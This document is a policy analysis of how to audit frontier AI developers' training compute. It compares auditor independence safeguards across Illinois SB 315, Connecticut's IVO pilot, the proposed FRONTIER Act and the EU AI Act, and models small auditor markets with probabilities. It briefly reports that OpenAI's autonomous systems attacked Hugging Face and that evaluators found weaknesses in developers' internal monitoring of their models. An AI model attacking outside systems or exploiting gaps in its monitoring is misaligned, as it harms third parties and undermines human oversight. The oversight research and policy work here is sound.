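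METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. METR can sample the model's attempts to look for misbehaviour. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters produced 5 trillion tokens in such a run. Producing them took 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on all of them took three times as much, for a total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An evaluator could read 10,000 attempts and learn a great deal about the model's behaviour without learning how much compute the run used, because a sample doesn't reveal how many attempts there were.

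### Who could do it

A compute auditor has to trace records and judge whether the claimed utilisation is plausible for the model and network. Model evaluators know how training works and can recognise a suspicious gap in a developer's account of it, but fewer of them will have audited an inventory or tried to explain an unusually high electricity bill.

Accounting firms have the opposite strengths. They can trace purchases and test whether an inventory is complete, but they might not notice if a developer counted only the main run and left out the practice text. The best team would probably combine two or three people from each background with an engineer who has run a large cluster. Many engineers with that experience work for developers, cloud companies or chip makers, or own shares in one.

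Nvidia could judge better than almost anyone how much useful work its chips can do. But it sells chips to the developers, has invested in several of them and trains large models of its own. If compute rules discouraged large training runs, it would sell fewer chips, so it has a reason to prefer low compute figures. As an auditor, it would also learn how its customers use rival chips, and it could use that information to set prices.

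Cloud companies' interests conflict just as much. Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic and rent computing power to it, while Google's own models compete with Claude. Microsoft has similar ties to OpenAI. An auditor from one of these companies could be lenient towards a developer the company has invested in, or use what it learned against a competitor. To interpret cloud records, the audit firm could instead hire an engineer who has left the industry.

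Any of these auditors would also have to keep what they learned secure. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A compute auditor holding several developers' parameter and token counts would be a more attractive target than METR.

### Close access and familiarity

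The argument for giving evaluators close access is that outsiders can't ask about things they don't know exist. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the one behind an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by prompting them.

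Short visits seem to have worked well. A METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. One METR employee and one Redwood employee also spent three weeks at OpenAI, with a similar result. Both developers presumably already had capable people working on these systems.

The same argument applies to compute. An auditor with free access to the scheduling system could search for large jobs directly. Von Arx said of conversations with employees that they "tell you what you're missing." For example, an engineer might mention an unreported run over lunch.

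But those lunches also create familiarity. Gyges argued that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. That may be too sweeping, since METR could keep staff with the closest ties off a project. METR's November disagreement with Anthropic also counts against the idea that friendship had made it unwilling to challenge the company, although one report written in the first weeks of the arrangement can't show what will happen after a year.

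Familiarity also builds up much faster when evaluators are embedded with a developer. A lead auditor who worked all 120 hours in the earlier cement example each year would reach the EU's five-year limit after 600 hours. An embedded evaluator working 40 hours a week reaches 600 hours in 15 weeks, which is less than Apollo's four months at OpenAI. A limit set in years would therefore do little to protect embedded evaluators' independence.

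Compute auditors don't need to be permanently on site. Safety evaluators have a good reason to stay, because misbehaviour can appear at any point in training. But a compute total can only increase, and auditors can check it afterwards if the developer has to preserve the records. An auditor could spend a few weeks on site after a large run, with unrestricted access to the logs and the right to interview any engineer.

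## Laws and proposals for licensed AI auditors in the United States and Europe

METR, Transluce and other evaluators work at AI developers only when the developers agree. Some lawmakers want to require outside audits, and some also want to license the auditors. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits from 2028, and Connecticut has approved a voluntary pilot that starts in 2027. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would license auditors nationally. The European Union already allows officials to appoint experts to examine a model.

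### Illinois requires audits from 2028

Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. They are required of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates.

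The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed its "frontier AI framework", a public document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The duty to have such a framework also begins on 1 January 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The first audits could therefore cover only a short period under the Illinois rules, although California already requires large developers to publish a similar document.

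The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. The law calls for an "independent audit" without defining independence, but it prohibits either company from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result.

Shares would clearly count as a financial interest, but it is less clear whether a consultancy contract would. A firm that earns $5 million a year from advising a developer wants to keep that income. But if every payment created a financial interest, the audit fee would too, and the law expressly allows the fee. Until a court or the state attorney general settles the question, a firm could probably help write a developer's framework and then audit compliance with it, although an emissions verifier in the EU could not do the equivalent.

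The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In American accounting, this phrase refers to established standards that require independence. No equivalent standards exist for AI safety frameworks, so the phrase might apply the accounting rules to AI auditors, or it might add very little.

Illinois does not limit how many years a firm or lead auditor may serve. It requires the audit report to list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer has 30 days to publish the report and may redact it only for reasons such as trade secrets and security, so it would struggle to justify hiding an auditor's consultancy work. Readers could also notice that the same person had signed for ten years, but the law would give them no grounds to object.

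State officials would have trouble judging the auditor's work. Illinois does not license auditors, and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The law does exempt any unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to receive some.

### Connecticut's voluntary pilot

Connecticut's legislators put a pilot for independent verification organizations (IVOs) into SB 5, an online safety bill, and then replaced the pilot in the same session. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes the replacement as "substantially similar". The governor signed the bill containing the replacement on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026).

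The new pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. SB 5's version would have run for three years from July 2027, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). SB 5 also required the state to sign a memorandum of understanding with each IVO, a requirement the new text omits.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant must explain which harms it wants to prevent, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure success. It must also submit its policies on independence and conflicts of interest. The act does not specify what these policies should contain, so a ban on consultancy or a limit on years of service would have to come from the applicant or the department.

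The department's commissioner may suspend or remove an IVO that is not independent or whose verification is misleading. The same applies if a verified model causes a harm that the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods.

Developers do not have to take part, as Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, noted when the bill passed. A developer that joins would pick its own IVO and presumably pay it, since the act provides no other source of fees. In return, it could use the verification as evidence if somebody sued over injury or property damage caused by its model, but not to defend itself against the state.

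In Connecticut, each IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, so a developer could look for a lenient standard as well as a lenient auditor. A cement works in the EU can look for a lenient verifier, but every verifier there applies the same emissions rules. Connecticut's department could prevent developers from shopping for a lenient standard by rejecting weak definitions.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. That is long enough to count the developers that joined, but probably too short to tell whether the IVOs judged rare harms correctly.

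### The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of audit

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. Like the Illinois law, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it groups them by revenue and spending over the previous three years.

Developers with more than $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development count as "large" and would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor would not need a licence, and the rules for the audit closely resemble those in Illinois: the developer picks the auditor and may pay it, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

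A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Besides the yearly audit, it would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess whether its framework and handling of risks are good enough. Judging this is harder than checking whether the developer follows its framework, because a developer can fully follow a poor framework. The five developers that have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP would probably all be very large, counting their affiliates.

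A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Regulations, due 180 days after the bill became law, would require IVOs to report their funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest.

Independence from a whole industry is a broader test than independence from one client. A strict reading could exclude nearly everyone, even METR, which relies on free access to developers' models. The test would also be hard to reconcile with IVOs earning fees from the developers they assess. The Under Secretary would have to decide how much dependence to accept, and could use the regulations to ban consultancy or require rotation, neither of which the bill itself does.

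### Losing the licence

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after certain findings, including that the IVO's application was misleading, that it has lost its independence, that its methods are obsolete, or that the models it verified failed to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

An IVO could keep its licence in that last case if it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, but the developer had failed to make them. This gives the IVO a reason to report problems in writing. An emissions verifier that finds unreported emissions gets no comparable protection for its accreditation.

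But the same provision makes the IVO an adviser, because its report must recommend any corrections the developer needs to make. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether it is adequate. In the next assessment, due within six months, the IVO would partly be reviewing its own advice.

The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft that officials had not seen. Officials could also read the unredacted report and the supporting evidence. In both respects, the bill is stronger than the Illinois law and the voluntary agreements at OpenAI.

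The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier finding. If a second IVO carried it out, the assessment could serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. However, the bill doesn't require a different IVO, and it lets the Under Secretary tell the developer to obtain the extra assessment, so the developer might choose who repeats the work.

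### Waiting for enough auditors

The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

To avoid requiring auditors before any are available, the bill starts the duty to retain an IVO one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take a client. If the same text became law on 1 March 2027 and the first such IVO received its licence ten months later, the duty would begin on 1 January 2029.

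| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2027 | Licensing regulations are due |
| 1 January 2028 | The first IVO with spare capacity receives a licence |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have retained a yearly auditor; the first report on the IVO market is due |
| 1 January 2029 | Very large developers must have retained an IVO |

A single IVO with room for one client would trigger the deadline for every developer. If the other IVOs licensed by 2029 could take only two more clients in total, two of the five largest developers would have no IVO to hire. Section 5, which contains the IVO duty, does not exempt them, and the penalty is up to $1 million a day.

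The market report could give some warning. Each year, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand and identify barriers to new entrants. It would also assess how independent the IVOs were from the industry and recommend changes to the law. In the example, the first report would reach Congress ten months before the largest developers needed an IVO.

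The bill could also end the Illinois audits before they begin. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as third-party auditing, and names SB 315 among the targeted laws. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it is voluntary. Even without the federal ban, the Illinois law lets developers comply by following federal rules that the state recognises as equivalent, if those rules include audits at least as strict.

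### Compute decides who needs an audit

The following table compares the American measures.

| Measure | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Consultancy ban | Rotation | Check of compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer may pay | None stated | None | Not required |
| Connecticut pilot | Developer, from up to five IVOs | Not stated, presumably developer | Left to each IVO's policy | Left to each IVO's policy | Not required |
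| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer may pay | None stated | None | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Not stated, presumably developer | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Not required |

In Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, the compute figure determines whether a developer needs an audit. If a developer with $12 billion of AI spending used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its largest model but reported 9 × 10²⁵, it would escape both audits, and no auditor would discover the error. To catch such errors, a compute audit would have to cover developers that report figures somewhat below the threshold as well as those that report crossing it.

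Auditors might come across compute figures at developers already covered by the rules. In Illinois, for example, a developer must publish a transparency report for each new model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the audit covers this duty. The auditor therefore needs to know which models crossed the threshold. A cautious auditor might ask for the compute calculations, but the law does not prohibit accepting the developer's list.

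Spending is easier to check, since financial auditors already examine it. A regulator could ask for a compute calculation from every developer that had spent more than $1 billion on AI in three years. That would catch the developer in the example, but it would also burden companies that spend heavily on running models and train only small ones.

### What the EU can check

Under the EU AI Act, the developer supplies the first compute figure. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it learns that the model will, if that is earlier. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate total compute before a large training run starts, so a notification can arrive well before training ends.

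The Act also requires developers to document a model's training compute, training time and known or estimated energy use. The Commission's AI Office can demand these documents and further information. It can then compare the compute figure with the energy figure, which is one of the basic checks in a compute audit. However, the developer supplies both figures.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission may appoint experts to carry out the evaluation, and they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

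Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the developer doesn't choose the evaluator, and the Commission presumably pays. But the article is an imperfect basis for a compute audit because it allows access to the model, including its source code, whereas a compute auditor mostly needs job logs, bills and chip inventories. The AI Office would have to obtain those through its separate power to request information, then ask the experts to interpret them. The Act doesn't require the experts to rotate, but this matters little if the Commission appoints them for single cases.

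The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The developers appoint these evaluators, who need relevant expertise, experience in testing models and adequate security. The evaluators test what the models can do and do not audit their compute.

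The Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the model's risks.

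The second exception avoids the problem in the FRONTIER Act, where a developer could face fines because no IVO had capacity. But the developer sets the terms for evaluators. If it offered two weeks of limited access and demanded control over publication, good evaluators might decline, and the developer could then report that its search had failed. The exception would be safer if the AI Office saw the terms of the public call and the reasons candidates refused.

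### Disclosure, public auditors or insurance

Researchers disagree about how well any of these systems can work while developers choose and pay their auditors. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues take the most moderate position in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want outside auditors with extensive access to confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. To protect the auditors' independence, they propose disclosing and limiting financial ties.

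The practical argument for this approach is that it can start with existing organisations. Disclosure would have prevented much of the damage in the FrontierMath dispute. Limits could rule out the worst ties, such as an auditor owning shares in its client. However, readers who learn that an auditor gets 40 percent of its income from one developer still can't tell whether this changed the findings. Disclosure also works poorly when the public can't see the evidence, and with compute it usually won't be able to.

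In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and concluded that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a company's governance and security under public supervision. A public body could appoint each of these firms from a pool so that developers don't choose their own auditors.

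Stein and colleagues base their case for public auditors on the size of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verifying what developers claim. A compute audit is less dangerous than testing whether a model can help make biological weapons, but it requires some of a developer's most closely guarded numbers, which is a reason to favour a public auditor. The main obstacle is staffing. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. Compute audits alone would need far fewer, but governments would still have to compete with the salaries developers pay.

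A public auditor also has interests of its own. A government that wants its national AI company to succeed might not look hard for a missing training run. A pool of auditors would only help if the body appointing them had no stake in the audit's result.

The third position is to replace the hired auditor with an insurer. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that IVOs' financial incentives might conflict with high safety standards because developers would typically select and pay them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers would stand to lose their own money if they underestimated the risk.

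For example, suppose an insurer sells a developer $1 billion of cover and estimates a 1 percent chance of a full claim each year. It expects to pay $10 million a year in claims, so it charges $12 million. If the true chance is 3 percent, it will pay $30 million a year on average and lose $18 million. An IVO that underestimated the risk in the same way would keep its fee unless the government took away its licence.

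The FRONTIER Act would widen this difference, because it would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few organisations of METR's size would enter the market, because one mistake could bankrupt them. The bill's definition of a catastrophe includes property damage above $1 billion, many times what METR raised in its recent fundraising.

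Insurance has weaknesses too. An insurer with a $1 billion limit loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to worry about the worst outcomes. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. An insurer competing for a developer's business might persuade itself that the risk was low, and many years could pass without a disaster before anyone found out whether its prices were right.

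A wrong compute figure does not itself injure anybody, so liability insurance would not normally pay out for one. Insurance could still help with checking compute use if premiums rose with the amount used. The insurer would then earn more by finding an unreported run, whereas an auditor hired by the developer risks losing a client by finding one. American insurers already check payrolls because premiums for workers' injury insurance depend on them. But more compute does not always mean more risk, and an insurer that considered a large model safe would have little reason to charge by the FLOP.

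### Whether competition and licences can keep auditors honest

Supporters of IVOs doubt that a government agency could do better. According to AI Frontiers, which criticises their case, they argue that agencies understand advanced AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules go out of date. They also argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition pushes them to improve their methods. Gillian Hadfield uses the term "regulatory markets" for such a system, in which developers must pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses and holds to its safety standards. Dean Ball has proposed a version called "private governance", which Fathom turned into model legislation.

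Proposals for licensed AI auditors have spread faster than laws establishing them. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organizations (IVOs). California's SB 813 failed this session; it would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards.

Competition can improve auditors' methods, but it also rewards them for pleasing their customers. In Gujarat, the customers were the plants being audited, so auditors competed by being lenient. Supporters of IVOs can reply that Gujarat's regulator barely read the reports, and that leniency would be risky under a government that measured outcomes and revoked licences. IVOs would then compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the government's standard, because an IVO that passed unsafe models could lose its whole business.

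The strength of this reply depends partly on how many clients an IVO has. Suppose an IVO has five clients that each pay $20 million a year, and one of them will leave if it gets a harsh report. The harsh report would cost the IVO $20 million a year, while losing its licence would cost $100 million a year. Leniency therefore pays only if the chance of losing the licence for it is below 20 percent. With two such clients, the threshold rises to 50 percent. An IVO with a single client would lose its entire income either way, so the threat of revocation would give it little financial reason to be honest.

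Revocation also requires someone to show that the IVO was wrong. This is difficult for catastrophic risk, because a model can be dangerous for years without causing a disaster. The FRONTIER Act also defines acceptable risk by weighing a model's anticipated benefits against its dangers, and two competent IVOs could disagree about that balance in good faith. A compute total is easier to check. If an auditor approved 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the preserved records showed 1.04 × 10²⁵, the regulator could identify the run the auditor missed and ask why.

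## Which safeguards survive in a market of a few developers and a few auditors

An auditor with only one or two clients has little reason to fear losing its licence more than losing a client. Other safeguards depend on the size of the market too, and one small example can test them all. Six AI developers each need a yearly compute audit, and four audit bodies have the skills to do it. Each developer hires one body and all six pay the same fee, so a body has 1.5 clients on average. (The real market looks similar, with nine evaluators, most of them small or specialised, for 12 to 20 developers.)

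### The consultancy ban

A consultancy ban works only if every developer can still hire an auditor. Suppose there are four auditors, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of having given a particular developer advice that disqualifies it from auditing that developer. Each developer then has two eligible auditors on average, which seems like enough.

Some developers will have fewer eligible bodies than the average. The chance that all four bodies have advised a given developer, leaving it with no eligible body, is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. The chance that all six developers have at least one eligible body is therefore (15/16)⁶ = 0.68, which leaves a 32 percent chance that at least one developer has none.

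A developer with only one eligible body can be audited but cannot choose its auditor. Of the 16 equally likely outcomes, four leave a developer with exactly one eligible body and one leaves it with none, so it has fewer than two in 5 cases out of 16. The probability that all six developers have two or more is (11/16)⁶ = 0.11, so there is an 89 percent chance that at least one has fewer than two.

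| Chance that the ban excludes a body from a given developer | Eligible bodies per developer, on average | Chance that at least one developer has none | Chance that at least one has fewer than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.6 | 0.06% | 2% |
| 1 in 4 | 3 | 2% | 27% |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 32% | 89% |
| 3 in 4 | 1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

Regulators have some control over the first column, because they decide which services the ban covers. A ban on designing counting methods, building logging software and giving advice that depends on the threshold would exclude fewer bodies than a list like California's, which includes bookkeeping and legal work. A ban on advising anyone in the industry would be far too strict here. If a body has a one in two chance of having advised any given developer, it has only a 1 in 64 chance of having advised none of the six, and there is a 94 percent chance that no body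 qualifies.

In practice, conflicts are not independent, because a firm that advises one developer probably advises several. In the extreme case, each body has advised all six developers or none. The chance of a shortage then falls from 32 to 6 percent, but a shortage would leave all six without an auditor.

With so few bodies, a developer could also use the ban to get rid of strict auditors. Two small consulting contracts might disqualify the two strictest bodies and leave the developer to choose between the other two. A regulator could prevent this by requiring audit bodies to refuse consulting work from all six developers while they hold a licence. The bodies would lose some income, but this is much less drastic than excluding them for past advice.

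### The fee cap

If a compute regulator turned the EU's 15 percent test for financial auditors into a strict limit, even a monopoly auditor with no other income would exceed it in this market, because each of its six clients would supply 16.7 percent of its fees.

Income from elsewhere can make up the difference. If a body has k clients that each pay a fee f, its total income is kf plus whatever it earns outside compute auditing. For f to be at most 15 percent of the total:

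outside income ≥ f × (6.67 − k)

At a fee of $200,000, a body with one client needs at least $1.13 million from other sources, and a body with two needs about $930,000. Together, the four bodies would need outside income more than three times the size of the whole market for compute audits. A medium-sized accounting firm could easily meet this condition, but a new specialist could not. The required income rises with the fee, so an auditor that did wider safety work and earned $20 million from its only client would need another $113 million from other sources.

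The cap therefore favours large, diversified firms, which are also the most likely to sell advice. If replacing specialists with such firms raised the chance of a disqualifying conflict from one in four to one in two, the risk of leaving a developer without an auditor would rise from 2 to 32 percent.

Brundage and colleagues also note that limits of 10 or 15 percent may be hard to meet because there are so few advanced developers, and that a higher limit may be necessary. But a specialist with two clients and no other income would need a limit of 50 percent, which would do very little to protect impartiality. Donations would help a non-profit meet a lower limit, but if it relied on a single donor, it would depend on that donor instead.

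### Rotation

Even a very small market could meet the EU's limit on lead auditors. Two people at the same body could audit one developer each, swap after five years, and swap back after another five. Each would have spent five years away from the old client, two more than the rule requires, and they could keep swapping until they retired.

A body with a single client needs a second lead auditor who has other work in the meantime. If two bodies have two clients each and the other two have one, the market needs eight lead auditors. Under the stricter rule suggested earlier, the successor must have neither led nor reviewed a recent audit of that developer, so each body needs at least three qualified people, or 12 in all. Finding that many seems possible but not easy. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people worldwide to evaluate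 the safety of advanced AI, and few of them will have traced a training run through job logs and electricity bills.

If developers insisted on a gap before a lead auditor moved to a competitor, the body would need yet another person to cover it.

Firm rotation demands much more, because each developer needs at least two firms without conflicts. If each firm has a one-in-two chance of a conflict with any given developer, the chance that all six developers have two eligible firms is only 11 percent. If a developer has only two, the departing firm can't return for some years, so the other knows it will get the contract and can raise its price. Both firms also know they will hand the client back and forth, which gives each a reason not to embarrass the other.

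A developer needs three eligible audit bodies to have a real choice of successor to its current one. If each of four bodies had a one in two chance of being ineligible for a given developer, all six developers would have at least three eligible bodies in about 0.1 percent of cases. If the chance were one in four, they would in 16 percent of cases.

### Assignment by lot and declarations

Random assignment makes no difference for a developer with only one eligible body. If each body has a one-in-two chance of being eligible for a given developer, on average about four of the six developers would have at least two bodies in the draw, and random assignment would still be worth using for them. One or two developers would have exactly one eligible body, and sometimes a developer would have none.

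Declarations of interest remain easy to review at this scale, with only 24 pairings. But if all four bodies have a conflict with the same developer, the regulator has no alternative auditor and would have to accept the one with the mildest conflict, with conditions.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task under the supervision of a lead auditor with no such ties. They would require auditors to justify and prominently disclose any departure from normal practice. They also recognize that appointing a respectable lead auditor to sign while the subcontractor does all the real work would get around the supervision condition.

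Declarations may also reveal that the four bodies have the same ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers and which has funded much AI safety research. A developer that objected to one body for this reason might find the same connections at the other three. A large market would probably include some auditors from outside the movement.

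### Suspension

Suspending one of the four audit bodies removes a quarter of the market's auditors. If each body has staff for two audits a year, capacity falls from eight audits to exactly six. If each body has a one-in-two chance of being ineligible to audit any given developer, the suspension raises the chance that at least one of the six developers has no eligible auditor from 32 to 55 percent.

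Under the AVR, a suspension takes effect as soon as the accreditation body notifies the verifier, which may appeal. An operator can usually find another verifier, but a developer in this example might not be able to replace a suspended auditor. The threat of suspension would therefore be as hard to believe as the threat of closing one of the Big Four. Fines and bans on taking new clients would be more credible.

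A suspension would do less harm if developers had to preserve their records, because the audit could then be done late and still be done well. Until it is done, the regulator could treat a developer that reports a figure just below the threshold as having crossed it, much as European authorities make a high estimate of emissions when an emissions report fails verification.

### How large a market each safeguard needs

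The next table reverses the calculation for the same six developers. It shows how many audit bodies each safeguard needs to keep the chance that any developer falls short below 5 percent, starting with the safeguards that need the fewest.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Bodies needed if the ban excludes 1 in 2 | Bodies needed if it excludes 1 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and preserved records | Any auditor | 1 | 1 |
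| Rotation of lead auditors | Two or three qualified people at the body that does the audit | No extra bodies | No extra bodies |
| Consultancy ban | One eligible body per developer | 7 | 4 |
| Suspension of one body | One eligible body per developer after the suspension | 8 | 5 |
| Random assignment, or firm rotation without a choice of successor | Two eligible bodies per developer | 11 | 6 |
| Firm rotation with a choice of successor | Three eligible bodies per developer | 14 | 8 |
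| Fee cap of 15 percent | Seven equal clients per body, or outside income | More bodies make it worse | More bodies make it worse |

With four auditing bodies, a narrow consultancy ban is workable, but every safeguard below it in the table is doubtful. The fee cap comes last because it requires more developers rather than more auditors. Four specialised bodies would need 28 developers between them to meet the cap.

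These needs conflict. Eleven bodies would make random assignment reliable even under a broad ban, but with six audits a year, at least five would have no client. No specialist could keep a trained team together with so little work. To enlarge the pool, a regulator has to find auditors who earn their living from other work, or have someone other than the client pay them to be available.

### Public payment or a common fund

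*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution Koivula and Tlaie estimate at $10 million to $50 million. A $200,000 compute audit would use only about 2 percent of the smallest contribution, so the fund could also pay auditors a retainer in years when they had no audit.

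Paying auditors from a fund makes the fee cap unnecessary, because no developer can withdraw an auditor's income. It doesn't create an eligible auditor for a developer that has none, so the 32 percent figure won't change until the retainers attract new auditing bodies or lead existing ones to stop selling advice.

The main danger is that the industry controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it, with advice from companies and civil society, partly because cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law. But they would have the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, provide the initial funding. Under the present system, a harsh report on one developer doesn't hurt its competitors and may even help them. If the six developers controlled the fund together, they would share an interest in easy audits for everyone, and all four bodies would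 depend on the same funder.

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed an essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposing an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that supervises US brokers. Such a body could conveniently assign compute audits too, but it should do so only if people from outside the industry control the assignments.

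Paying auditors from taxes avoids the shared paymaster but creates another problem. Bova (2024) used game theory to model a government that wants to encourage auditing but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. In the model, badly designed incentives easily prevent a sustainable market from developing. One plausible reason is that a flat payment rewards careless and careful work equally, so public payment would need repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

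Brundage and colleagues also list insurers and business users of AI as possible payers. They endorse no model, but wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. A few weeks before that date, Illinois still lets the developer choose and pay its auditor.

### A public auditor

A government could employ the auditors itself. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in industries with high risks and few companies, such as aviation. Their measure of concentration for advanced AI assumes six developers. They did not test whether public auditors performed better, so the pattern doesn't show whether governments chose wisely.

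A public compute auditor could be small. If an audit takes five people eight weeks, six audits a year would take 240 person-weeks, the work of five or six full-time staff. With reviewers, managers and some spare capacity, the office might need ten people. At $300,000 each, including overheads, it would cost $3 million a year, two and a half times the price of six private audits at $200,000 each. That is cheap for a government, but public pay scales may make it hard to hire the staff.

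A public office has no consulting clients, so it would be eligible to audit every developer. Its staff could still have old friends at a developer or own shares in one, so it would need the same personal declarations and limits on lead auditors as a private body.

A state may be a customer of its national AI companies as well as wanting them to succeed. Suppose a defence ministry is waiting for a model that its developer says used 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The public auditor finds an unreported run that takes the total above 10²⁶, so the developer must do safety work that delays delivery. The ministry and the auditor answer to the same government, and ministers may care more about the delivery than about the audit.

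The AVR deals with a milder version of this problem by clearly separating the accreditation body's structure and tasks from those of the authorities that run emissions trading. A public compute auditor would similarly need to be outside the ministries that fund, promote or buy AI. It would help if the auditor reported to the legislature and had a budget fixed for several years. These measures would not fully convince foreign competitors, who might suspect the auditor of treating local developers more leniently.

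### A second body to repeat the audit

Repeating audits can reduce the harm from a poor choice of auditor. Brundage and colleagues mention that one way an oversight body could inspect an audit's quality is to have a separate auditor redo it with the same access. If each repeat cost half as much as the original, repeating all six compute audits would cost $600,000 a year.

If the second team comes from the same market, each developer needs two eligible bodies. If each of the four bodies has a one-in-two chance of being eligible, five developers in 16 would have to go without a repeat check. The bodies would also be judging each other's work. A body that exposes a competitor's mistake this year may have its own work checked by that competitor next year, so both would benefit from being lenient. But a checker that hopes to win the client has a reason to exaggerate what it finds. Barring the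 checker from taking over the client would remove that incentive, but it would also leave the developer with one fewer auditor to choose from in a market of only four.

A small public office would be a better checker. It would need no clients, and only about three people to repeat six audits at half the effort. If the private body and the public office have different reasons to be lenient, a false figure has to get past both. This kind of checking is probably the best use of a public auditor in a country that can't hire ten specialists or doesn't trust its government to audit alone.

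The developers' strongest objection would be that a second team doubles the number of outsiders who see their parameter and token counts. They could limit the risk by keeping the evidence in a secure room on their own premises and requiring both teams to work there.

### Auditors from other fields

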